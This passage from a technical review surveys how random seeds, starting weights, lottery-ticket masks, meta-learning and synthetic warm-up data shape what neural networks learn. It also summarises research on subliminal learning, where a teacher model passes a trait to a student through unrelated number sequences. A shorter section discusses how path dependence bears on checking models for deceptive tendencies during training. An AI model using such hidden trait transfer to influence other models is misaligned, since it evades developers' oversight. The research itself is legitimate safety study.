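Training the full network on the reweighted examples added 30 points, while using them only to choose a mask added 7. Pruning added almost 12 points on top of reweighting, so most of the combined gain came from training on the examples that separate the two rules.

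The original random draw contributed little here. Park and colleagues found that resetting the remaining weights to their starting values limited accuracy, and that continuing from the trained weights worked better.

In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) remove whole neurons or filters from a trained network without retraining it, leaving the other weights in the selected layers unchanged. Their search for which ones to remove uses labels for both the task and the cue, and counts examples that contradict the cue more heavily. On digits with colored backgrounds, where the cue agreed with the label in 99.7% of the training examples, this raised accuracy on a balanced test from 66.1% to 90.8%. However, an earlier method that trained the weights with a loss designed to counter the cue reached 97.3% on the same problem.

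The search became less reliable when contradicting examples were scarce. On corrupted photographs, where the type of corruption was the cue, it helped when the cue was right in 95% or 98% of the training examples but not when it was right in 99% or 99.5%. Cue labels are not necessary, since De Moura Matos and colleagues could guess them from the predictions of a network trained for one pass over the data. On photographs of faces, where the task was to identify hair color and perceived gender was the cue, using the guessed labels raised accuracy from 76.5% to 87.5%. But guessing works only if the network learns the unwanted cue first and some examples contradict that cue.

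Researchers can also introduce extra information when they choose between finished masks. In toxic comment detection, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose from 59.6% to 80.4% when they used a separate validation set to choose the mask, but only to 67.9% without that choice.

### Tickets that shorten grokking

A mask can also carry information from a network that has already learned the general rule. In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) trained a network on 40% of the sums in addition modulo 67. The network generalized after the usual long delay. They then removed the 60% of its weights closest to zero, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. This time, accuracy on the held-out sums rose almost together with training accuracy.

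The ticket removes most of the delay in the second run, but it relies on information from the first run, which has to go through that delay. Masks taken before epoch 25,000, when the original network had not yet generalized fully, produced subnetworks that didn't generalize fully either. The researchers also used accuracy on the held-out sums to tell when the network had generalized.

Minegishi and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for why the ticket generalizes sooner. The first is that removing weights lowers the weight norm, which some accounts of grokking treat as the main cause of the delay. But a full network with its starting weights shrunk to match the ticket's norm still generalized much later than the ticket. The second is that having fewer weights is enough. But when they used three established methods to choose a mask before training, at the same sparsity as the ticket,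 the resulting networks all did worse than the full network. Neither control kept the successful mask and redrew the weights, so these comparisons don't show how much the particular random draw mattered.

They also applied edge-popup to a network that had memorized its training sums. Without changing any weights, the search found a subnetwork that got 92% of the held-out sums right after 2,000 epochs. Ordinary training with weight decay, starting from the same kind of memorizing network, got all of them right by epoch 1,400.

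## How much models differ when only the random seed changes

Training the same network several times with different seeds shows how much chance affects the rule it learns. In the sorting task, the seed alone could determine which of two algorithms the network learned. Researchers have also compared language models trained with different seeds, where the training data was not designed to allow two solutions.

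### Path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as how sensitive a model's behavior is to the details of its training. In its example of high path dependence, feature A helps a network learn feature C, and feature B helps it learn feature D, but C and D can't coexist. Anything that leads the network to learn A first therefore affects the final model. With low path dependence, the network ends up with the same features whichever it learns first. The paper also describes a case in which a network seems to have settled on C or D until a new component appears late in training and replaces whichever one it had.

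If path dependence is high, developers can check a model for deceptive tendencies midway through training, while it is still simple enough to examine, and expect the result to hold. An early intervention that steers the model toward accepting correction should also last. If path dependence is low, later training can undo the intervention and invalidate the check. Choosing the starting weights is the earliest intervention, so it is especially exposed to this problem.

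High path dependence also has disadvantages. Two companies could follow nearly the same training recipe and get models with different safety properties. It would also be hard to give training a simple general bias, such as a preference for small circuits, because the result would depend on which solutions training can easily reach. Hebbar and Hubinger took no firm position on how path-dependent training is, and expected the answer to vary by task and architecture.

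In the comments on their post, one reader argued that most current architectures have basically no path dependence, because repeated training runs give such similar results. Another reader objected that even if all the seeds give the same result, a small deliberate intervention could still change it. If only one random start in 10¹⁵ led to a different result, nobody would find it by trying seeds, but a designer doesn't have to draw starts at random. The second reader's example was a small network trained to separate two classes of points. An extra penalty on the weights during the first 100 or so steps changed the boundary between the classes, and the new boundary persisted for at least 5,000 steps after the penalty ended.

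A reply accepted that such a push would probably work but declined to call this path dependence, since the path makes no difference in ordinary runs. Comparing seeds can show that training can reach at least two outcomes, but it can't rule out steering, because unusual starting weights might lead to a different outcome even when the seeds agree.

### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of a small classifier that turned BERT's output into an answer.

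On ordinary test examples, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. The researchers then tested them on sentences built to expose a shortcut, which is to answer "yes" whenever all the words of the second sentence also appear in the first. The shortcut fails if the first sentence is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and the second is "The lawyer visited the doctor". The correct answer was "no" for all the sentence pairs in this table:

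| What makes the shortcut fail | Lowest accuracy | Mean | Highest accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive sentence | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Guessing would give 50%. Some copies therefore almost always followed the shortcut, while others often took the grammar into account. The ordinary test did not reveal this difference.

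But even the best of the 100 copies averaged only 55% accuracy across the five kinds of sentence, so a designer who kept it would still have a model that often fell for the shortcut. On passive sentences the seed made almost no difference, because nearly every copy got nearly every pair wrong. So when copies trained from different seeds agree, they may all have learned the same wrong rule.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data equally well and that small details determine which one a copy reaches. A follow-up by Juneja and colleagues supports the idea that these solutions are distinct. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja's team sorted the copies by whether mixtures of their weights stayed accurate, the test that lottery ticket researchers also use. This gave essentially the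 same two groups as sorting them by their reliance on the shortcut.

The BERT experiment doesn't show how much of the variation came from the classifier's starting weights, because the order of the examples changed too. Data order alone can matter a lot. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six runs adapted the same speech model from identical starting weights. The seed controlled only the data order and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The runs' word error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on recordings from the same source as the training data, but by 8.57 points on recordings from another source. Further runs without dropout pointed to data order as the main cause, though the study did not control small numerical differences between runs.

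### Counting brackets or checking their nesting

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, varied the two sources of randomness separately in 270 small transformers trained to accept or reject strings of brackets. In the training data, every acceptable string, such as (()), had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested. Every unacceptable string, such as )), failed both conditions. A network could therefore classify these strings correctly by either counting the brackets or checking their nesting. Strings such as )( distinguish the two rules because the numbers match but the nesting is wrong.

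All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. For each of 18 combinations of settings, the researchers used five sets of starting weights and three data orders. Changing either the starting weights or the data order often moved accuracy on the separating strings by 10 percentage points or more, and sometimes by more than 90. The two had similar effects overall, so fixing only the starting weights leaves much of the variation in place.

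Depth and weight decay mattered more than either. The table counts the networks that clearly followed one of the rules on the separating strings:

| Layers | Networks trained | Counted on every string | Followed nesting on at least 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 |

No seed led a one-layer network to the nesting rule. With more layers, most networks fell between the two strict categories in the table, but two-layer networks leaned toward nesting and three-layer networks varied widely. Weight decay made results more consistent across seeds, pushing two-layer networks toward nesting and the others toward counting.

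Some one-layer networks followed a third rule on the separating strings, accepting any string that began with an opening bracket. This rule would have failed on the training data, and the networks didn't use it there. Li and colleagues think it is a leftover from early training that the networks learned to suppress only on strings like those in training. The rule appeared in 18 of 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay and in none trained with it. If they are right, weight decay can reduce path dependence by removing what a network learned early and no longer needs.

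The researchers could also predict a network's rule without showing it any separating strings. They looked for attention heads that tracked violations of nesting on ordinary strings. Among the deeper networks, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the separating strings. The method missed about a third of the networks that mostly followed that rule. It could help a designer choose between seeds, but the researchers knew what to look for inside the networks because they already knew both rules.

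### Seeds in language-model pretraining

McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if each copy of BERT had also been pretrained separately. To study pretraining, *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled 50 runs of Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The runs covered five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. Each seed changed both the starting weights and how the training text was divided into batches.

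Models of the same size learned at a similar pace and reached similar accuracy, except for two of the largest, whose loss jumped suddenly during training. However, the models often disagreed on individual multiple-choice questions. Their agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa, peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. For questions with four equally popular answers, 0.5 would mean that two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time.

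Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used some of the same runs to find when the differences arise. They compared the probabilities that models with different seeds gave to the next word or word fragment. Until about step 16, the models' predictions hardly changed. They then became more alike until about step 256, as all the models learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, when the models began to use context, their predictions moved apart sharply, even though all of them were getting better at predicting text.

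After step 2,000, the larger models slowly became more similar again, but the smallest ones did not. This could mean that path dependence falls as models grow, but the largest model in the comparison had only 410 million weights. These results are averages, and similarity varied between words. The models ended up similar on common words and grammatical words such as "the", but on rare words they disagreed more at the end of training than before it began. Seeds therefore seem to matter most where the data provides little evidence, which is where a designer would most want to know which rule a model follows.

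### Subliminal learning and the shared start

Another way to look for lasting effects of the starting weights is to test whether models that share them can influence each other in ways that other models can't. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described what they call subliminal learning, in which a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model by training on data unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives a typical example. Researchers instruct the teacher to be obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tune the student on those numbers, and it sometimes starts to express a love of cats.

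Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about a student and teacher that start from the same weights w₀. Suppose the teacher acquires its trait through a small change in its weights, to w_T. The student then trains to match the teacher's output on some unrelated input x. For a network with one output, the approximation used for the lazy regime gives the difference between their outputs:

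gap = (w_T − w₀) · φ(x)

Here φ(x) again lists the slopes of the output with respect to the weights. If the loss is half the squared error, the student's first step is the learning rate times the gap times φ(x). Multiplying this step by the teacher's change shows whether the two point in similar directions:

(student's step) · (w_T − w₀) = learning rate × gap²

A square is never negative, so the student's first step can't point away from the teacher's change, whatever the input. If the gap isn't zero, the step points partly in the same direction as the teacher's change. When that change was a single gradient step toward the trait, a small enough step also moves the student toward the trait.

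In the two-input model, for example, let the trait be an output of 2 on the input (1, 0), and suppose the teacher acquired it by moving from weights (0, 0) to (2, 0). Two students train only on the teacher's output for the input (1, 1), which is 2. The student that starts from weights (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), so its output on (1, 0) rises from 0 to 1 and it acquires half the trait. The student that starts from (1, 3) ends at (0, 2), so its output on (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0. Both students match the teacher on the training input, but only the one that shares the teacher's starting weights moves toward the trait.

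The theorem covers only small changes near the shared start. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee that later steps will keep pointing the same way. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested this with a network that had one output for each of the ten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits. The student had the same starting weights as the teacher and trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

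The student never trained on a digit, but it recognized 55% of them on average over 100 seeds, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual seeds ranged from 26% to 76%. About 78% of the student's training steps moved it at least slightly toward better digit recognition. The part of each step in that direction was tiny, but when the researchers removed it, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student still learned to match the extra outputs just as well. Many small changes in a consistent direction were apparently enough to pass on the skill.

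### Transfer between models that start differently

The theorem shows that shared starting weights can be enough for a trait to transfer, but not that they are necessary. Some researchers concluded that they are necessary, partly because Cloud and colleagues had not found transfer between models with different starting weights. For example, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the student can trace the number patterns back to the trait only if it has the same starting weights as the teacher.

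Tang, Anand and Paulo showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026) that this is wrong. They fine-tuned teacher models to prefer a particular animal, had them generate number sequences, and fine-tuned student models on 10,000 of those sequences. They then compared each student's probability of naming the animal with that of control students trained on numbers from models without the preference.

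In the theorem, the shared start is the weights from which the teacher and student begin fine-tuning, so both must come from the same pretrained model. Tang and colleagues also tested models that shared only the random weights from which pretraining began. Such models have different weights by the time fine-tuning starts. The table gives the share of runs in which the student was more likely to name the animal than any control student was, for the same pair of models and the same animal. The last column gives the typical size of the increase in those runs, in percentage points.

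| Model family | What the teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every control | Median increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia | The whole pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | Random starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo | The whole pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Random starting weights only | 37% | 2.1 |
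| OLMo | Training text only | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 |

These shares would rarely exceed 6% by chance, so the trait transferred in every condition. It even transferred between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures and can't share starting weights. But sharing the whole pretrained model increased transfer far more than sharing any one ingredient of its pretraining.

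The percentages are less suitable for comparing conditions, because the conditions used different model pairs, student training settings and mixtures of animals. In the dog runs alone, the Pythia figures are 54% for shared starting weights, 28% for shared data order and 14% for neither, so the apparent disadvantage of sharing the data order in the full table comes at least partly from the mixture of animals. Conditions with more training settings also had more controls for each pair, which makes it harder to beat every control.

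In matched comparisons, Tang and colleagues found that sharing starting weights helped in Pythia. The dog preference increased by about 8 percentage points more on average than when models shared only the data order, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The random starting weights therefore still had a detectable influence after 143,000 steps of pretraining. In the OLMo runs, which tested only one animal, the elephant, sharing the training text appeared to help more than sharing the starting weights, but the difference was only about 1 point and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17).

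How much the starting weights mattered also depended on the training method. When students learned from the teacher's full set of next-word probabilities, the preference transferred in all four Pythia conditions, and students that shared the teacher's whole pretrained model had no consistent advantage.

Part of the signal may lie in the numbers. Tang and colleagues made artificial sequences that preserved only how often each number came first in the teacher's output. When the teacher and student were copies of the same model, these sequences still passed on 40–92% of the preference in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. If models with different starting weights learn similar associations between numbers and words, a student could pick up the preference without sharing the teacher's starting weights. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

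While preparing the comparison, the researchers found that three of the released PolyPythias models were mislabeled. They were supposed to have the same data order as the original Pythia model but different starting weights, but by step 1 of training, the original model's starting weights had replaced the new ones. Preferences still transferred much less well between these models and the original than between copies of the original. Anyone relying on the labels would have attributed this drop to different starting weights, although the models had all trained from the same ones. Tang and colleagues trained replacements for their own experiments and confirmed that three of the suite's main seeds had different starting weights.

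They also trained the original model again with the same starting weights, data order and version of the training software, but on 8 processors instead of 32. This changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding errors. Preferences passed between the original and the copy only about as well as between models that shared their starting weights but saw the data in a different order.

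## Starting weights constructed to carry a chosen bias

Random starting weights can have effects that last through all of pretraining, but nobody chooses those effects. A designer can work out suitable starting weights by hand for the two-input model, but not for a large network. Researchers can instead train the starting weights on many practice tasks for which they know how the network should generalize.

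### Learning where to start

Training over many tasks to find a start from which new tasks are quick to learn is a form of meta-learning. Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced the best-known method, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), in 2017. It repeats four steps:

1. Sample a task, with some training examples and some test examples.
2. Copy the current starting weights and train the copy briefly on the training examples.
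3. Measure the trained copy's loss on the test examples.
4. Discard the copy and adjust the original starting weights so that a copy trained in the same way would do better on the test.

Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, write the goal as a formula. In slightly different notation, MAML looks for the starting weights θ that minimize

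Σ L_test(θ − η·∇L_train(θ))

Here ∇L_train(θ) is the gradient of a task's training loss and η is the learning rate, so the expression in parentheses gives the weights after one training step. The sum is over the tasks. The objective measures the loss after training, so good starting weights can have a high loss before training.

The two-input model shows how the adjustment in step 4 works. Suppose the training example is (1, 1), the test example is (1, 0), and both have a target of 2. From (0, 0), a training step with a learning rate of 0.5 leads to (1, 1). These weights fit the training example, but their output on the test example is 1, which is too low. Raising the first starting weight would raise that output, while raising the second would lower it, because the output on the training example would start closer to 2 and training would add less to both weights. MAML therefore raises the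 first starting weight and lowers the second. With a learning rate of 1 for these adjustments, the starting weights move to (0.5, −0.5), then to (0.75, −0.75), and approach (1, −1). From there, one ordinary training step on (1, 1) gives the intended weights (2, 0).

These starting weights work for only one target, however. Suppose the tasks still follow the first input, but half have a target of 1 and half a target of 3. The best compromise is still to start at (1, −1), but the outputs on (1, 0) after training are then 1.5 and 2.5. The starting weights encode a guess at the average answer rather than a general preference for the first input.

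In a network with more than one layer, the starting weights can favor a rule and not just a particular answer, because they determine how fast each input's contribution changes. Suppose all the weights in the diagonal network start large, but those for the first input start ten times as large as those for the second. Training on (1, 1) with a target of c then gives the first input about 99% of the total weight, whatever c is.

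*Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) describes two roles for the starting weights. They contain machinery that later training can reuse, and they shape how new evidence changes the network. The paper suggests that most of a MAML-trained network could hold this machinery, while weights near the output control how the network selects and recombines it. This is consistent with earlier findings that features in the main body of such networks changed little during later training.

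### Turning a preference into practice tasks

McCoy and Griffiths used MAML to give a network a preference they had specified in advance, a method they call inductive bias distillation. They described it in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023), which *Nature Communications* published in 2025.

They started with a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution over hypotheses before any data comes in. Their hypotheses were formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. A short program defines each language by combining basic operations. For example, one program produces an A, then one or more Cs, then either an F or a B, so its language includes ACF and ACCB. The prior gives languages with shorter programs a higher probability, so it favors simple rules.

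A neural network can't train on a probability distribution directly, so McCoy and Griffiths sampled languages from the prior and used each as a practice task in MAML. For each language, they trained a copy of the network on some strings, then adjusted the starting weights based on the copy's errors on other strings. The network was an LSTM, an older architecture that processes a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal memory. The method worked less well on transformers.

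The researchers then trained the network on 56 languages that they had withheld from meta-learning. To reach a given score, a network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian program that searches through possible rules. The network with meta-learned starting weights needed nearly as few examples as the Bayesian program. The two networks had the same architecture and trained on each language in the same way, so the difference came from their starting weights. The meta-learned network took at most 2.5 minutes to learn a language, whereas the Bayesian program took between a minute and a week.

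McCoy and Griffiths also trained both kinds of network on 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children. The meta-learned start lowered perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely candidates a model has for the next word, from 19.75 to 19.67. This difference was consistent over 40 runs but tiny, perhaps because the starting weights matter little when there is so much text to learn from. With a small network and one thirty-second of the text, the meta-learned start lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2.

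The starting weights had a clearer effect on sentences unlike those in ordinary speech. One test used sentences with nested phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue." The network with the meta-learned start usually handled deep nesting better. It also had a stronger tendency to predict that a sentence it had just seen would appear again. The researchers had expected these effects because the basic operations in the formal languages included repetition and copying. Without the nested phrases, the two networks were equally accurate on one set of test sentences, at about 73%.

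Marinescu and colleagues applied the method to a task in which people have to choose between rules. Each object had four yes-or-no features, and learners saw 9 of the 16 possible objects, sorted into categories A and B. They could learn a complicated rule that fits all nine, or a simple one that treats some as exceptions. For example, a rule that uses only the first feature sorts seven of the nine correctly.

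The researchers sampled 10,000 concepts from a prior that favors short logical rules, meta-learned starting weights from them, and then trained the network on the nine objects. Its answers closely matched those of human volunteers (R² = 0.95), including on objects that neither had trained on. For one of these objects, people chose category A 82% of the time, and the network gave that category a probability of 84%. A network with random starting weights gave category A a probability of 52% for every object, so it had not learned even the training examples. The comparison therefore shows that the meta-learned weights made training much faster. It does not show that an ordinary network would settle on a different rule.

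### Whether the preference itself carries over

McCoy and Griffiths favored simple languages when choosing what the network practiced on, but that doesn't show that the network acquired a preference for them. To test this, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, created 5,000 languages and meta-trained some networks mostly on the simple ones and others mostly on the complex ones. If the preference carried over, the networks trained mostly on complex languages should have generalized worse, but the researchers found no clear difference.

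They also meta-trained networks on just one language. Meta-training on a language that requires counting, such as the one containing abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc and so on, could help as much as meta-training on all 5,000. Languages that require no counting or similar memory, such as the one containing a, aa, aaa and so on, were much less useful. The researchers conclude that meta-training had given the networks a mechanism, probably a counter, that later training could use. GRUs, a related kind of network that earlier work had found unable to count in this way, gained nothing from the same meta-training.

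Goodale and colleagues didn't look inside the networks for a counter, and the preference for complexity they describe was really for medium complexity, since their most complex languages were still fairly short to describe. Their results are still a warning for designers, because they show that a network can do better after practicing on tasks that express a preference without acquiring the preference itself. The English results don't settle whether the network acquired the preference, because machinery for repetition and copying could also explain why it handled nested phrases better and expected repeated sentences.

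Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, object that MAML doesn't instill a prior. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout learning, whereas MAML only changes the starting weights. Training then uses the usual loss function, which has no term for simplicity.

*Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (2018) offers the strongest reply. If training stops early, the weights stay near their starting values, which favors solutions close to them. In linear models, stopping early is exactly equivalent to placing a Gaussian prior over the weights. For other networks, the equivalence is only approximate. Well and colleagues add that the resulting prior isn't guaranteed to be the one the designer specified, and that MAML doesn't determine when training should stop.

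The stopping point mattered. McCoy and Griffiths had trained on each language for 6 to 15 passes over the data in the settings that Well and colleagues examined. When Well and colleagues extended training to 55 passes, the loss on new strings gradually rose while the training loss fell. They report this overfitting in all 56 languages, though it was less visible where most test strings also appeared in the training set.

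They also questioned the original score, which considers only the 25 most common strings in a language. Many of these are short and appear in the training data. In the language ab, aabb, aaabbb, a network that has learned the rule should be able to match any number of As with the same number of Bs. Well and colleagues tested how far the meta-trained network could do this:

| Training strings | Most As in a training string | Most As it could match |
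| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 45 |

The Bayesian program learned the exact rule, which works for any length. The network never got far past 50, and a ten-thousandfold increase in training data didn't help. But in the top row, the network counted correctly to 51 after training on ten strings with at most four As, so it had probably acquired most of its ability to count during meta-learning. Well and colleagues accept that MAML may be an effective way of choosing starting weights, but they dispute the claim that it transfers a Bayesian prior.

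### Different architectures and distant tasks

If starting weights can carry a bias, the same bias might work in networks with very different designs. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, meta-trained 430 models of four kinds. They used LSTMs, transformers, multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) and convolutional networks (CNNs). In an MLP, every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, while a CNN applies the same small filters across an image.

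In one task, the networks learned a logical rule about pictured objects from five labeled examples. In another, they learned to tell apart 20 handwritten characters from five examples of each. The networks with random starting weights trained for 200 steps and the meta-learned ones for a single step:

| Architecture | Rules, random start | Rules, meta-learned | Characters, random start | Characters, meta-learned |
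| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP | 63.5% | 82.3% | 28.5% | 75.3% |
| CNN | 71.7% | 84.2% | 73.6% | 94.9% |
| LSTM | 71.5% | 84.9% | 8.3% | 26.0% |
| Transformer | 71.6% | 85.8% | 11.9% | 89.6% |

For the logical rules, meta-learning reduced the gap between the best and worst architecture from about 8 percentage points to less than 4. With 15 examples, the gap shrank to less than 1 point. For the characters, the transformer had been far behind the CNN but almost matched it after meta-learning, while the LSTM still did badly. The starting weights can therefore make up for an unsuitable architecture on some tasks but not all.

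Bencomo and colleagues used Meta-SGD, an extension of MAML that also learns how far and in which direction each weight should move during training. The improvement therefore reflects the combined effect of the starting weights and the learned training step.

The same models failed on tasks that differed too much from those in meta-training. Bencomo and colleagues had the networks learn from noisy examples to compute the remainder after division by a given number. They used divisors from 1 to 20 in meta-training, then tested the networks on divisors from 21 to 40. The table gives the mean squared error for image inputs. Each network had 100 examples, one for each whole number from 0 to 99, so the examples covered every possible input.

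| Architecture | Familiar divisors, meta-learned | New divisors, meta-learned | New divisors, random start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP | 0.09 | 53.9 | 31.1 |
| CNN | 0.13 | 55.0 | 29.2 |
| LSTM | 0.04 | 92.2 | 49.0 |
| Transformer | 0.16 | 84.4 | 39.7 |

On the new divisors, every meta-learned network did worse than a network that started from random weights and trained for ten ordinary steps. An error of 92.2 means the LSTM's answers were typically off by almost 10, compared with 0.2 on familiar divisors. The researchers plotted an LSTM's answers and found that they still followed patterns like those of the small divisors, despite contrary evidence in the data. More training might have corrected this, since the meta-learned networks took only one step.

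How far a new task was from the practice tasks mattered more than whether it was new. When the practice tasks used odd divisors up to 39 and the test tasks used even ones up to 40, the networks' errors were only between about 0.8 and 2.5. A learned bias seems to work on tasks that lie between the practice tasks but can be harmful beyond them, and the designer may not be able to tell in advance how far away the real task is.

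The CNN handled a milder change of this kind better than the transformer did. When the researchers restricted the practice characters to ancient alphabets, the transformer's accuracy on new alphabets fell from 89.6% to 55.4%, while the CNN's fell only from 94.9% to 89.8%. Some of what a CNN needs for images comes from its design rather than from the practice tasks.

### Warming up on rule-generated data

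Meta-learning takes a lot of compute for large models because each update of the starting weights requires a round of training. A simpler approach is to train a network normally but briefly on artificial data, then start pretraining from the resulting weights. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) did this with data generated by short computer programs, such as balanced brackets, sorted lists, and sequences with repeated symbols removed. Unlike the documents used in midtraining (extra training on text between pretraining and fine-tuning), this data contains no information about the world.

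In small transformers, practice on brackets raised accuracy at finding one item in a long list from about 10% to 98%. To find out why, the researchers shuffled the trained weights within each layer, which preserved their sizes but destroyed their arrangement. Accuracy dropped sharply. The benefit therefore depended on structure that the practice data had put into the weights, rather than on initialization scale, which was enough to steer the networks that learned to sort.

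That structure can also hinder learning. A network that had practiced removing repeated symbols found the right item in the list only 18.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% from a random start. When the researchers kept only the attention layers and drew new random values for the rest, accuracy rose to 88.9%. They then combined these attention layers with other layers from a network that had practiced a different task. This combination averaged 89.3% accuracy on four tasks, compared with 57.4% from a random start, so a useful start can be assembled from parts of different networks.

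The approach also sped up language model pretraining. With 2.1 million tokens of artificial data, a model needed 55% as much web text to reach the same loss. Jiang and colleagues tested models with up to 1.3 billion weights, and the advantage persisted after fine-tuning.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) extended such experiments to models with 7 billion weights and to 100 billion tokens of pretraining. Each warm-up lasted 500 steps. In models with 3 billion weights, the benefit had not faded by the end of the longest runs, when practice on brackets raised average benchmark scores by 1.2 to 1.6 points. With 7 billion weights, the gain was 1.0 point after 75.5 billion tokens. Five hundred steps of ordinary text had almost no effect, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

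However, the bias that lasted was apparently not the intended one. Earlier researchers had chosen nested brackets because sentences also have a nested structure, and they expected practice on them to help models learn grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared four kinds of artificial data in models with 3 billion weights:

| Warm-up task | Benchmark average | Grammar test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching brackets | +1.3 | +0.5 |
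| Matching brackets with extra markers | +0.9 | +0.6 |
| Predicting how a grid of cells changes | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Removing repeated symbols | −7.2 | −2.3 |

Practice on the grid of cells, which has no grammar, helped about as much as practice on brackets. Across 12 combinations of model size and training text, practice on brackets improved grammar by a stable margin in only one. It made models better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a text in all 12, though not always by a stable margin. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the useful tasks teach a model to look up a specific earlier position. They suggest that removing repeated symbols may have done so badly as a task because it requires only a record of which symbols have appeared.

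The same task was among the most useful in Jiang and colleagues' experiments with language models. The two teams used different models and training settings. Jiang and colleagues also found that the length of the artificial sequences and the number of warm-up steps affected which tasks helped. Nobody has tested which difference explains the conflict. For now, a designer can't assume that a warm-up task that helps in one setup will be harmless in another.

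Researchers have also produced harmful starting weights on purpose. In 2019, Shengchao Liu, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and Dimitris Achlioptas first trained an image network on random labels, then on the correct ones. With ordinary training, the network still fit the correct labels, but it did much worse on new images than a network that started from random weights. With the usual regularization, which includes weight decay, the bad start did no lasting harm. A designer should expect regularization to weaken the effect of good starting weights too.

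### Practice tasks need known answers

All the helpful starting weights came from tasks for which the researchers could generate correct answers. MAML also needs test examples that reward the intended generalization. When Goodale and colleagues meta-trained on a single language, for instance, the training strings were 1 to 10 symbols long and the test strings were 11 to 20. Meta-training therefore favored starting weights that helped a network generalize from short strings to longer ones.

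A designer could try the same approach with the network that told stars from moons by their position. Each practice task would use a new pair of shapes. Each shape would have a fixed position in the training pictures, but its position would vary in the test pictures. MAML would then favor starting weights from which a network learns to classify by shape, even though position fits the training pictures equally well. If the positions stayed fixed in the test pictures too, both rules would classify them correctly, and MAML would not favor either.

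Warm-up training requires less of the designer, who needs only a program that generates the data. But it includes no check of how the new starting weights affect later learning, which is why researchers could aim for grammar and get better retrieval instead.

If correct answers are available for the real task, the designer can usually train on them directly. Constructed starting weights are most useful when answers are easy to generate for practice tasks but hard to get for the real one. The designer then has to rely on the bias carrying over from the practice tasks to the real task. In Bencomo and colleagues' networks, the bias did not carry over from small divisors to larger ones.

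There is still no general way to turn a description of a bias into starting weights. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) lists this as a goal for future research and notes that choosing a training method or architecture for a dataset is still largely trial and error. Jiang and colleagues suggest that because a few lines of code can generate their artificial data, a formula might produce equally useful starting weights without any training.

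## Pretrained language models as starting points for alignment training

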